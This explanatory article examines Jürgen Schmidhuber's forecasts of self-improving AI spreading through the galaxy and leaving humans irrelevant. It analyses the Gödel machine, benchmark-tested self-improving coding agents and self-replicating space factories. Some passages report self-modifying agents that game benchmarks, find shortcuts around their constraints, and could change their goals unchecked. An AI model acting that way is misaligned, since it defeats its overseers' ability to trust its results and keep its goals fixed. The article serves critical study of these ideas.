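# Jürgen Schmidhuber on AI's expansion into space and the irrelevance of humans

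## Schmidhuber and the claims he has made

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, is a German computer scientist who works on artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple computing units. He is scientific director of IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Switzerland, and co-chairs a centre for generative AI at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. For at least a decade, he has also told general audiences that AI will surpass its makers, leave Earth and fill the galaxy. He says that humans will not play a large part in this and that he sees nothing wrong with that.

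ICLR's *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), the biography that the machine-learning conference printed for one of his talks, dates the ambition behind these forecasts to the age of 15, when he planned to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. His 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich was a first attempt. It started from genetic programming, a method in which a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps those that do best at some task and varies them to produce the next batch. Schmidhuber applied the method to itself, so that it would breed better ways of breeding programs, then better ways of finding those, and so on. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), he describes these as the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI improves the methods by which it, or its successors, improve. He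 says "concrete" because the British mathematician I. J. Good had speculated about an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s but had no algorithm for one. Schmidhuber had very little computing power to run his own algorithms, since by his estimate computation cost about a hundred million times more in 1987 than in 2026.

Schmidhuber became known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and learns what to keep in memory and for how long. He and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published the best-known paper on it in 1997. Twenty years later, by his own count, LSTM was used for speech recognition on more than two billion Android phones and for 4.5 billion Facebook translations a day. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, has since replaced it in most work on language. Schmidhuber has quarrelled for years over who deserves credit for what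 in deep learning, notably with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the field, so his claims to have been first are best read as his side of a dispute.

On 24 September 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI appointed Schmidhuber Chief Scientific Advisor, alongside his existing positions. The role returns him to the subject of his 1987 thesis. According to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), he will travel to Tokyo regularly and help guide the company's new Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which aims at a compounding cycle of discoveries that improve machine intelligence. The company also credits the thesis with shaping its own systems, though it is not a neutral judge of its adviser's influence. One of these systems is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose name recalls Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a design for a program that rewrites its own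 code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The appointment gives him a professional stake in the first of his predictions.

### Terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task. The term refers only to the system's ability, not to how the system would use it.

A *utility function* is the formal measure of what an agent is trying to maximise. A chess program's utility function might assign 1 to a win, 0 to a loss and a half to a draw, and the program then picks the move with the highest expected score. If we swap the 1 and the 0, the same program will try to lose, even though its understanding of chess hasn't changed, so an agent's skill doesn't determine its aim. This matters for Schmidhuber's picture of the future because he expects a great variety of AIs with partly conflicting utility functions, rather than one superintelligence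 with one aim. No human will have written many of these functions. Programs can generate them automatically, and he says his own laboratory had evolved some before 2000.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A future in which humans survive but no longer influence what happens on a large scale (*human irrelevance*, for short) may therefore count as an existential catastrophe, depending on what one thinks humanity's potential was.

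### Five claims

Schmidhuber usually presents his view as a single story that runs from the first learning machines to the far end of the universe. The fullest written version is *Falling Walls*, an essay he wrote for Scientific American in 2017 ahead of a conference in Berlin. The story contains five claims of different kinds, and it helps to consider them separately because evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

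**AIs will improve themselves beyond humans.** Schmidhuber bases the timing of this prediction on computers becoming about ten times faster per dollar every five years, as he says they have since Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer between 1935 and 1941. The largest LSTM networks of 2017 had around a billion connections. He estimates that the human cortex has over 100,000 billion, from more than 15 billion neurons with some 10,000 connections each. At that rate, closing the roughly 100,000-fold gap takes five tenfold steps, or 25 years. He therefore expects cheap networks as large as a human cortex, with much faster connections, by the early 2040s, and cheap machines with the raw computing power of ten billion human brains a few decades later.

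Schmidhuber does not claim that size alone will produce a mind. He writes that LSTM is insufficient for a true AI because it needs a teacher. To supply what LSTM lacks, he relies on his work since 1990 on *artificial curiosity*, which rewards an agent for learning something new about its world and not only for completing tasks that others set. He expects curious systems to reach the level of a small animal first, then a monkey and soon afterwards a human, and to keep improving until they hit the limits of computability and physics.

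**Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will expand into space**, because most of the energy and material they want is there. The biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. Space is hostile to humans but suits robots built for it. He expects AIs to begin with self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt, then transform the solar system and spread through the galaxy. Once transmitters and receivers are in place, AIs could travel between them as data, by radio.

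**They will mostly lose interest in humans.** Here the prediction concerns motives, which is a harder thing to forecast than hardware prices. The wording in the Scientific American essay is more careful than the summaries of it tend to be. Some AIs, he writes there, will remain fascinated with life, at least as long as they do not fully understand it, while most will find the opportunities in space more interesting. That is a statement about the majority of a large and varied population. It leaves a minority with its attention still on the Earth, and it attaches a condition to that attention which could lapse. (He has put the point differently on other occasions.)

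**They will therefore not harm humans.** Schmidhuber infers this from the premise that AIs have little interest in humans and so have no reason to hurt them. This indifference argument also needs the premise that AIs harm only what they take an interest in, or at least that whatever they do in pursuit of other things leaves humans with enough to live on. It is the only one of the five claims that he does not make in the 2017 essay. He says there that humans "won't play a significant role" in the spread of intelligence, but he doesn't say whether they will be safe.

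**All this is a welcome step toward complexity.** This claim is partly factual and partly a value judgement. The factual part is that the universe has been moving toward higher complexity and that AI continues this movement, in a step Schmidhuber compares to the origin of life more than 3.5 billion years ago. The value judgement is that humans should be content with this. Directly after the sentence about humans' insignificant role, he writes "But that's OK", and he calls it a privilege to witness the beginnings. Someone could accept the factual part and still be appalled by what comes next.

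In the essay, Schmidhuber derives human irrelevance from competition alone. He grants that some humans may try to keep up by having their brains scanned and running as software, which he considers physically plausible. But he argues that to compete among rapidly evolving AIs, these uploaded minds would have to change until nothing recognisably human was left. If he is right, humans will have no large-scale role even if every AI remains interested in them and fond of them.

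### The record since 2016

At WIRED2016, a technology conference, Schmidhuber said that by 2050 there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt, and that AI would colonise the galaxy "a few million years later". Futurism reported the talk under the headline *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, which mistakenly applies his date for the factories to the colonisation. The AIs he described would be somewhat like scientists, exploring out of curiosity and setting their own goals. He said humans would not play a big role, "but that's ok".

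The following summer he gave a keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), dated 8 June, reprints a text by the International Telecommunication Union. He said human-level AI would arrive within the next few decades, though no one could say exactly when, and superhuman AI very soon after. AIs would set their own goals and expand where humans could not follow. The expansion would start this century and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, a figure he repeated in the essay later that year. That is about a tenth of the few million years he had given in 2016. Because the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, the shorter figure requires travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light with few long stops, while the longer one allows much slower travel or longer stops. In the keynote he also spoke of a universe that "wants" to become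 intelligent, whereas the essay describes only the universe's path toward complexity.

By 2023 Schmidhuber was emphasizing a date for the turning point. In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023), a piece in the magazine Luckbox, he describes a pattern that he says he found in 2014. He divides the time since the Big Bang into ever shorter intervals between major events, and the series converges around 2040, a date he calls Omega and others call the singularity. His hardware forecast gives a similar date, the early 2040s, but he bases it on the price of computers rather than on a selection of historical milestones. In May 2023 the Guardian ran an interview under a headline in which the "father of AI" called the technology's rise inevitable and nothing to fear, a reassurance that his 2017 essay had left out.

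In a talk for an educational series by the Spanish bank BBVA, transcribed on organism.earth as *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Schmidhuber added a distinction between the near and the far future. In excerpts on the site's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber’s* page, he says that the near term will be very much centred on humans, and that only in the long run will AI develop in a way that people cannot follow. This is consistent with his earlier claims, but it leaves listeners with a different impression, because the human-centred near term is the part that matters to them. According to the site's summary of the talk, he also stresses that AI goals should be aligned with human values. This fits his view of the near term but is hard to reconcile with his view of the long run, in which AIs choose their own goals.

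In 2026 he lectured on the far future in several countries. AI4I's *IAS continues with Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026) records a lecture in Turin on 30 March. The abstract, Schmidhuber's *Past, Present, Future, and far Future of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), begins with his laboratory's work in 1991 and then places it in the history of the universe. On 9 May he spoke at a communications festival in Rovinj, Croatia, under the title "Modern AI and the Future of the Universe". Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026) is an admiring trade-press report of the talk, so its paraphrases need some caution, but it covers the familiar themes of self-replicating machines, shrinking intervals between historical leaps, and humanity as an early stage of intelligence and possibly not the last. On danger, it reports him saying only that AI does not *necessarily*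 mean the end of humanity, which is a much weaker claim than that AIs will have no reason to do harm.

Most of these claims have hardly changed in ten years. Schmidhuber still says that the resources are in space, that AIs will go and get them, that humans cannot follow, and that the right comparison for this expansion is the origin of life. He also reuses some phrases, saying in both the 2017 keynote and the essay that humans are not the "crown of creation".

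However, Schmidhuber's emphasis on the physical world has grown. In 2017 he described AI progressing from the level of a small animal to that of a monkey and then a human. Instead, systems that write essays and computer programs arrived well before any robot with the all-round dexterity of a small animal. He acknowledged this in Rovinj, saying that AI dominates the digital world but has not yet conquered the physical one, where systems like ChatGPT cannot replace people even in simple manual tasks. In his technical note of September 2026, he writes that self-improving software has become practical, but similarly concedes that *full* recursive self-improvement will also require hardware that improves itself. His statement on joining Sakana AI is about "physical AI" that can simulate the world and act in it. On 26 October he gave the keynote at the company's Tokyo symposium to more than 400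 people, according to Sakana AI (2026). The event's title described a path from world models (the internal simulations that let an agent try out actions before taking them) to "real-world AI".

Physical work matters most for the expansion into space. A chatbot can improve without touching anything, but a factory in the asteroid belt has to mine, smelt, assemble, repair, and build another factory that can do the same. In 2016 Schmidhuber expected trillions of such factories by 2050. Ten years later, by his own account, machines still cannot take over simple manual work on Earth.

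## Machines that improve and build themselves

In his technical note of September 2026, Schmidhuber reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a learning algorithm written in a universal programming language, one that can express any computation, with instructions that let the algorithm change its own code in any computable way. A surrounding framework keeps only the useful changes. This definition excludes most programs that adjust themselves as they run. A network that learns new images faster because it has practised on older ones does not qualify, since its way of learning stays the same. A program that only tunes a setting, such as the mutation rate in an evolutionary search, does not qualify either.

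Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which changes are useful. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber developed the success-story algorithm to judge changes by their results in an agent that never starts over. At times set by the agent's own program, the algorithm checks whether reward has come in faster since each past self-modification, and undoes the modifications that fail the check. He reports that this worked well in challenging experiments, on computers that cost 100,000 times more per calculation than today's.

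But such an algorithm can judge a change only after the agent has used it, and an agent cannot test a plan for its whole life and then start over using the result. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed replacing slow tests with proofs of how the tests would turn out.

### The Gödel machine, step by step

The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to their own provability. Schmidhuber explains in Serious Science's *Gödel Machine* that any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine when someone loads the right software. One part of this software, the problem solver, acts in the world and can be any conventional learning program, even a mediocre one. Another part, the proof searcher, runs alongside it and looks for improvements to the whole program, including the proof searcher itself.

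The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it may assume without proof. Hardware axioms specify how each instruction changes the computer's memory from one time step to the next. Reward axioms attach costs to actions and values to events, so that a robot might lose points for bumping into an obstacle. Environment axioms limit what the outside world can do, and they can be loose: it is enough to assume that the world follows some unknown probability distribution from a given set. Further axioms supply arithmetic, probability theory and the machine's own starting code. (This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.) The last ingredient is the utility function, which in the standard version is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

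u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here t is the present time step, T is the last step of the machine's life, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value given the state of the machine and its environment.

The searcher tests short programs that write proofs, because going through all possible proofs in order of length would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Each program gets a share of the running time proportional to a probability assigned in advance, which is higher for shorter programs, and the searcher doubles the time budget each round. The programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observed fact about the machine's memory, so they cannot introduce an invalid step.

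The search is for one kind of theorem, which compares two futures from some time t₁ onward:

u(switch to the new code at t₁) > u(keep the present code at t₁)

Keeping the present code includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. Once it has a proof, the machine checks that t₁ has not yet passed and then hands control to the new code, which may overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from this comparison and states that, if the axioms are consistent, a rewrite proved in this way is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The comparison also covers all later rewrites that the present one prepares for, so the machine needs no second program to check the first.

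Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours to live and earns one unit of reward per hour. It considers a rewrite that takes 50 hours to install, during which it earns nothing, and then doubles its hourly reward. Switching is worth 950 × 2 = 1,900 units. Keeping the present code is worth at least 1,000 units, and possibly more, because the machine might still find a better rewrite. Suppose it can prove from its axioms that keeping the present code is worth at most 1,500 units, whatever its search may find. Since 1,900 is more than 1,500, the machine has proved that switching now is better, and it rewrites itself.

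Now suppose a rewrite would replace the machine's utility function with one that awards a million units for every idle hour. By the new function, the rest of the machine's life would be worth a billion units. But the theorem uses the existing function, by which an idle machine earns 0, which is not more than 1,000. If the axioms are consistent and true, no proof of the theorem can exist, so the machine does not make the rewrite.

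### What happens to the goal

A Gödel machine thus keeps its original goal. Schmidhuber allows it to change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one, which might happen if a simpler function led to the same behaviour with less computation. The machine may not keep its intelligence, however. He notes that if repeating one action forever brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher. A badly specified goal is as safe from revision as a good one. He adds that because physical hardware makes errors, a realistic machine would have to treat its theorems as true only with some probability.

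In his talks, by contrast, Schmidhuber describes AIs that set their own goals. Part of the conflict disappears if we distinguish the problems an agent works on from the standard it uses to choose them. An agent driven by artificial curiosity keeps inventing new problems but chooses them all by the same standard. If that standard were a Gödel machine's utility function, the machine would set its own goals in the everyday sense without ever changing its final goal.

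Users are another source of the variety of goals he predicts. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview from more than a decade ago, he says that once someone publishes a workable recipe, many users will plug in different utility functions, often partly in conflict with human goals, and competition will decide which of them spread (his survivor argument). On this account, each machine keeps the goal it was given, so whoever first switches on a Gödel machine determines what it will pursue for as long as it runs. That is more influence than humans seem to have in his talks. However, this depends on the proof requirement, and a machine that accepts rewrites on weaker grounds is not guaranteed to keep its goal.

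### The price of proof

Proofs of this kind are very hard to find. The searcher is guaranteed to take at most a constant multiple of the time that the fastest suitable proof-writing program would need, but the constant is one divided by that program's assigned probability. For a program of 20 binary instructions, the constant is 2²⁰, or about a million, and each further instruction doubles it.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory. He argues that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. This defence is weak because humans often adopt unproved improvements when tests look good, and so did his own success-story algorithm.

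Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that the proof requirement rules out some real improvements. They score a program 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. To certify that a new program beats an old one, a checker has to prove that the old one will never output 1. For programs that may run forever, no procedure can list all the cases in which this is true. Any fixed proof checker that accepts only real improvements therefore misses infinitely many others. Schmidhuber had answered an earlier form of this objection by pointing out that a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited life. Moser and colleagues' results partly support him. If running time and the number of proposals are capped, exhaustive testing finds an improvement whenever there is one. But the cap changes what the tests measure, which matters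 for the machines that people have actually built.

Logicians raised another difficulty for machines that reason about successors like themselves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, and Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, applied it to Gödel machines. Suppose a machine reasons within a formal theory T and considers switching to a successor that will also act on whatever it proves in T. To show that the successor will act well, the machine must prove in T that whatever T proves is true. This would imply that T is consistent, since a contradiction cannot be true. But Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The machine therefore cannot approve even a successor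 almost identical to itself.

The machine could give its successor a slightly weaker theory, which its own theory can prove sound. But each rewrite then uses up a level, so a machine that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. Letting the machine trust its own reasoning is even worse. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone or something eventually presses a certain button. If it trusts its future reasoning, it can argue that at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later, so it does not need to press it now. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

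None of this refutes the global optimality theorem, which assumes consistency. The question is how often a machine could use the theorem. Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine may be unable to prove any action strictly better than continuing unchanged, because it cannot rule out that its unchanged self is inconsistent and will happen to adopt the best possible policy through a faulty proof. They show that their own method of justifying rewrites fails here, but not that every method must. Still, their argument is hard to reconcile with Schmidhuber's suggestion that some rewrites, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine, may be easy to justify. He sketches such cases without writing out a proof.

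The proposed repairs all give something up. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite, but Schmidhuber's optimality argument requires all of the software to be modifiable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) replaces the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, with two new ones that avoid the obstacle. For systems built on language models, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, so the assurance about the machine's goal covers only that period. Fallenstein and Soares have a more ambitious partial solution, an infinite sequence of theories in which each can trust the next about claims that can be checked up to any given time, such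 as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". It allows unlimited rewrites, but only for claims of this form.

### Testing instead of proving

The current systems named after Gödel no longer use proofs. In 2025, Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own software. A coding agent is a language model with surrounding software that lets it read files, run commands and edit programs. Each new version is tested. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a growing archive of past versions, any of which can be the starting point for the next modification. A version that scores poorly can therefore still lead to successful ones, which helps the search escape dead ends.

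The test was SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the agent gained 30 percentage points, more than doubling its score. It must therefore have started below 30 percent. Sakana AI takes better coding scores to mean that the agent has also become better at improving itself, which is plausible because self-improvement is a coding task.

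*Huxley-Gödel Machine* challenges that assumption. A high-scoring agent can produce worse successors than a lower-scoring one. Suppose one agent solves 40 percent of the problems but its modified versions solve only 38 or 41, while another solves 35 percent and its versions solve 50 or 55. A search that selects agents by their own scores will build on the first, though the second produces better versions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates each agent by the combined scores of its descendants. With exact values for this rating, it could simulate the choices of a Gödel machine, under certain assumptions. In practice it has to estimate the rating from the descendants tested so far.

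The method beat earlier self-improving coding agents on two tests, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, and used less computing time. An agent that had improved itself with the small model GPT-5 mini then ran with the larger GPT-5 on another version of the first test, SWE-bench Lite. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that it matched the best officially checked agents designed by humans. The model could be swapped because the agent had improved only the software around it. By Schmidhuber's definition this is a partial case of self-improvement, since the agent could not change the learning algorithm that produced the model.

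The absolute scores on SWE-bench Verified mean little, because faulty tests lower them and problems leaked into training data raise them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests, which reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. An agent's gain over its own ancestors is more reliable if both used the same language model, although some of that gain may come from adapting to the quirks of the test.

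Even with a flawless test, an agent's updates could make it worse. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score but lower true quality. For example, an agent might be able to solve all ten tasks on a test, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, it scores 5 but can solve only five of the tasks, even with unlimited time. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional retesting with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss. Sakana AI reports similar problems in practice, with self-modifications that pass benchmarks but then fail in deployment, and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints.

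University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes another response, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator evolves along with the agent. Its designers argue that a fixed test eventually limits how far the agent can improve. Making the test harder over time removes that limit, but it also changes the standard for accepting a rewrite, which was fixed in Schmidhuber's design. None of these successors requires proof that a rewrite serves the original goal, so a rewrite that changed the agent's goal would pass as long as the scores rose.

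### AI research by AI in late 2026

The largest laboratories already use AI to develop AI. Anthropic says that AI writes more than 80 percent of the company's code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans supervise that work, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

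These companies are measuring their own products, and other evidence suggests that agents still need people for part of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' results. Two cases are a small sample, but they suggest that agents are better at running experiments than at reaching conclusions that experts will accept.

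Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI and then joined OpenAI, makes a similar diagnosis. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in the German magazine Der Spiegel, he says that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. According to Schlak, Anthropic's developers have to check the machine-written code line by line. Yang argues that the loop may stop after the first round if a system cannot tell whether its last change was good. In Schmidhuber's terms, the labs have automated much of the rewriting, but people still supply much of the framework that determines which rewrites are kept.

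In the same article, Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia whose start-up works on self-improving AI, puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five. Investors have put more than 650 million dollars into his start-up's pursuit of this goal, which makes his modest two-year estimate more informative than his five-year one. Better measurement would help settle the question. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies measurement good enough for governance as the subject the fewest people work on.

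Schmidhuber has long been more confident than this. In the *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he rated the probability that a human-level AI would improve itself to massive superintelligence within hours or days as "high for the next few decades". His main reason was that some of his own work seemed "almost there", and he listed the Gödel machine first. Those decades are not over, but progress since then has come mostly from large language models and from testing rather than proof, so it lends little support to his reason.

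### Machines that build machines

Schmidhuber thinks even a perfect software loop would not be enough without self-improving hardware. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine paper, where he imagines a machine that will run for 100 years and has a hard problem to solve. It might prove that it should spend ten of those years building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. If it received no reward during that time, the new hardware would only have to raise its yearly reward by a little over 11 percent to increase its lifetime total, because 90 years at the higher rate would then yield more than 100 at the old one.

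The proof would be harder. Axioms can describe a computer's instruction set exactly because it is a finite list that engineers wrote down, but they can't describe ore, worn bearings or contaminated silicon exactly. Testing is also slower, because a new chip has to go through a factory first, while a program can try out a change to its code in minutes.

In July 2026, Schmidhuber described a "civilization of machines" to Der Spiegel. According to Schlak, he expects the real leap in intelligence once an AI can find its way in the physical world as well as a human. Robots would learn to operate the machines and tools that only people have been able to handle so far, and could use them to build more robots. The growing population would replicate and improve itself. He called self-improving hardware "the ultimate form of scaling on the path to superintelligence". He also says in the article that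 the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power. But people make the hardware that provides computing power, in some of the most complicated factories there are, and robots would have to take over that work as well.

Robots would first need general manual skill, including the ability to pick up irregular objects, use tools made for human hands and notice when something has gone wrong. They would then have to keep a production line going for months, which means repairing its machines and each other. They would also have to make every part they need. If robots could make 99 percent of a new robot but people supplied the chips, the number of new robots per year could not exceed the number of chip sets people delivered.

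Even a closed production loop might only make copies. The mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines that build machines produce ever simpler ones below a certain threshold of complexity, but can produce more complex ones above it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, a machine needs a complete description of its structure to replicate, but to improve itself it needs a description of how it works, including how it makes mistakes and responds to changes. A robot with a perfect blueprint could copy itself, but to build something better it would also have to find out whether the new design works. Yang considers this step unsolved for software, and for a robot each attempt would use up material and factory time.

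## Expansion through the galaxy

Schmidhuber argues that AIs would leave Earth if robots could run a whole production chain without people. His argument has four premises: most energy and matter lie off Earth, space suits robots better than humans, factories that copy themselves multiply exponentially, and the speed of light is no obstacle to entities that can wait for thousands of years or travel as radio signals. These premises concern what AIs could do, so to conclude that they will fill the galaxy, he also needs a reason why at least some of them would choose to.

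### Energy and material in space

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius, so its share of the light is:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,371 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 1 / 2,200,000,000

Schmidhuber's "less than a billionth" is therefore correct, and so is the rounder figure he gives in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Juergen Schmidhuber*, that the rest of the solar system gets two billion times more solar energy than Earth. But nearly all of that light passes through empty space, and using it would require building collectors. In the asteroid belt, two to three times as far from the Sun as Earth is, a collector would receive a quarter to a ninth as much light as the same collector near Earth.

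Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out in *Eternity in six hours* what it would take to use the Sun's output for expansion. They assume that technology can eventually copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task people can perform, including those that require the general manual skill robots still lack. They then ask what known physics allows.

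Their comparison of crews and machines supports Schmidhuber's second premise. A spaceship carrying human couples, life support and a factory could in principle reproduce itself at its destination, but it would weigh thousands of tons and depend on the crew getting along. For a machine that does the same job, they take 500 tons as a cautious upper limit, from a design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980. They prefer a figure of 30 grams, based on living things. A one-gram acorn, they point out, is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. However, an acorn grows in soil, with air and water around it. Space is hard on machines too, because radiation damages chips and there is no air to carry heat away. The machines' main advantage is that they can shut down for the journey.

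### A trillion factories by 2050

Schmidhuber's most testable prediction, which Futurism reported from his 2016 talk, is that there will be trillions of self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt by 2050. If every factory builds one copy of itself in each round, one factory becomes about 1.1 trillion after 40 doublings (2⁴⁰). To reach that number by 2050, the factories would have had to double about every ten months if the first had started work in 2016. They would have to double about every seven months if it started at the end of 2026, and about every three months if it started in 2040.

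Freitas's design would need 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it would gather fuel slowly. At that rate, 40 doublings take 20,000 years. But much faster growth is physically possible. Armstrong and Sandberg describe machines that take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of thin mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. They assume that the machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels, a tenth of the available energy goes into launching material, half the material is usable, and processing it takes five years. On these assumptions, one square kilometre of collector can launch enough metal in five years to build several hundred more. The new collectors then power the next round, and Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years.

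Schmidhuber needs roughly that growth rate, since one factory can become a trillion in 24 years only if the number grows about 320-fold every five years. However, a mirror is much easier to make than a factory that produces its own chips, motors and tools. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that the mining and processing machinery is already in place and fully automatic.

No self-replicating factory of this kind exists in 2026. The largest sample a spacecraft has brought back from an asteroid is the roughly 120 grams that NASA's OSIRIS-REx delivered in 2023, and that asteroid orbits near Earth, much closer to the Sun than the main belt. In his 2024 talk in Spain, Schmidhuber told a twelve-year-old questioner that no AI-driven robot could do what a boy his age can do with a football, or come to his house and fix the wiring. He advised the boy not to neglect skills that need fingers. To build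 a trillion factories in space by 2050, robots would have to learn manual work, learn to build their own successors from raw rock, and reach the belt, all early enough to leave time for 40 doublings. The date is very unlikely to hold, but the rest of his argument would work equally well with a later one.

The belt has enough material for this, since a trillion 500-ton factories would use about 0.02 percent of its mass. But after another twelve doublings they would use most of it, so factories growing exponentially would soon run out of nearby rock. After that, growth would depend on how fast the machines could reach new material.

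### Crossing the galaxy

If we take "a few" to mean three, Schmidhuber's 2016 and 2017 timescales for filling the galaxy imply these average speeds:

- 100,000 light-years / 3,000,000 years = 1/30 of the speed of light, or about 10,000 km per second
- 100,000 light-years / 300,000 years = 1/3 of the speed of light, or about 100,000 km per second

Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at about 17 km per second, would need about 1.8 billion years to cover the same distance. Published estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy tend to be longer than Schmidhuber's. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) gives a range of 1 to 100 million years, so his 2016 figure falls within it and his 2017 figure is below it.

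The time probes spend stopped at each star can matter more than their speed in determining how long it takes to cross the galaxy. Suppose probes travel at half the speed of light in hops of ten light-years. Each hop takes 20 years, and crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 hops. If the probes stop for 30 years at each star to build the next ones, the crossing takes 500,000 years. With Freitas's figure of 500 years per copy, it takes 5.2 million years. The fast timescale therefore requires either very quick factories or very few stops.

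In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes make few stops. A probe coasts between stars without using fuel, so reaching a distant star takes little more energy than reaching a near one, and a civilisation with a swarm of collectors could launch probes directly at a huge number of stars. Two or three generations of probes would then reach nearly every star in the galaxy. Crossing the galaxy at half the speed of light takes 200,000 years, which agrees with Schmidhuber's later figure.

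Travel by radio would not speed up the first wave, because a machine has to carry a receiver to each new star before other AIs can follow at the speed of light without a spacecraft. Armstrong and Sandberg consider 100 terabytes a reasonable estimate for the connections in a human brain. A link carrying a billion bits per second could send that much in a little over nine days, but the signal would then take up to 100,000 years to arrive. A question and reply across the whole galaxy would take 200,000 years, so AIs at opposite ends could share an origin but could hardly make decisions together.

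### The reachable universe

The title of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper refers to the energy needed to reach other galaxies. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output, collected by the swarm around it, would be enough to launch probes toward every galaxy that fusion-powered probes could reach. Giant electromagnetic guns would launch the probes, which would use their rockets only to slow down on arrival. Probes with fission rockets would need only half an hour of the Sun's output, but they could reach far fewer galaxies.

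Braking makes this difficult. To stop a 30-gram machine travelling at half the speed of light, a fission rocket needs a starting mass of 31 tons. At 80 percent of the speed of light it needs 32 million tons, because it must also slow the fuel it has not yet burned. The six-hour figure also depends on the machine being tiny. With Freitas's 500-ton machine, it rises to 11,400 years. That is still short on a cosmic scale, but the project would use all of the swarm's power for longer than civilisation has existed.

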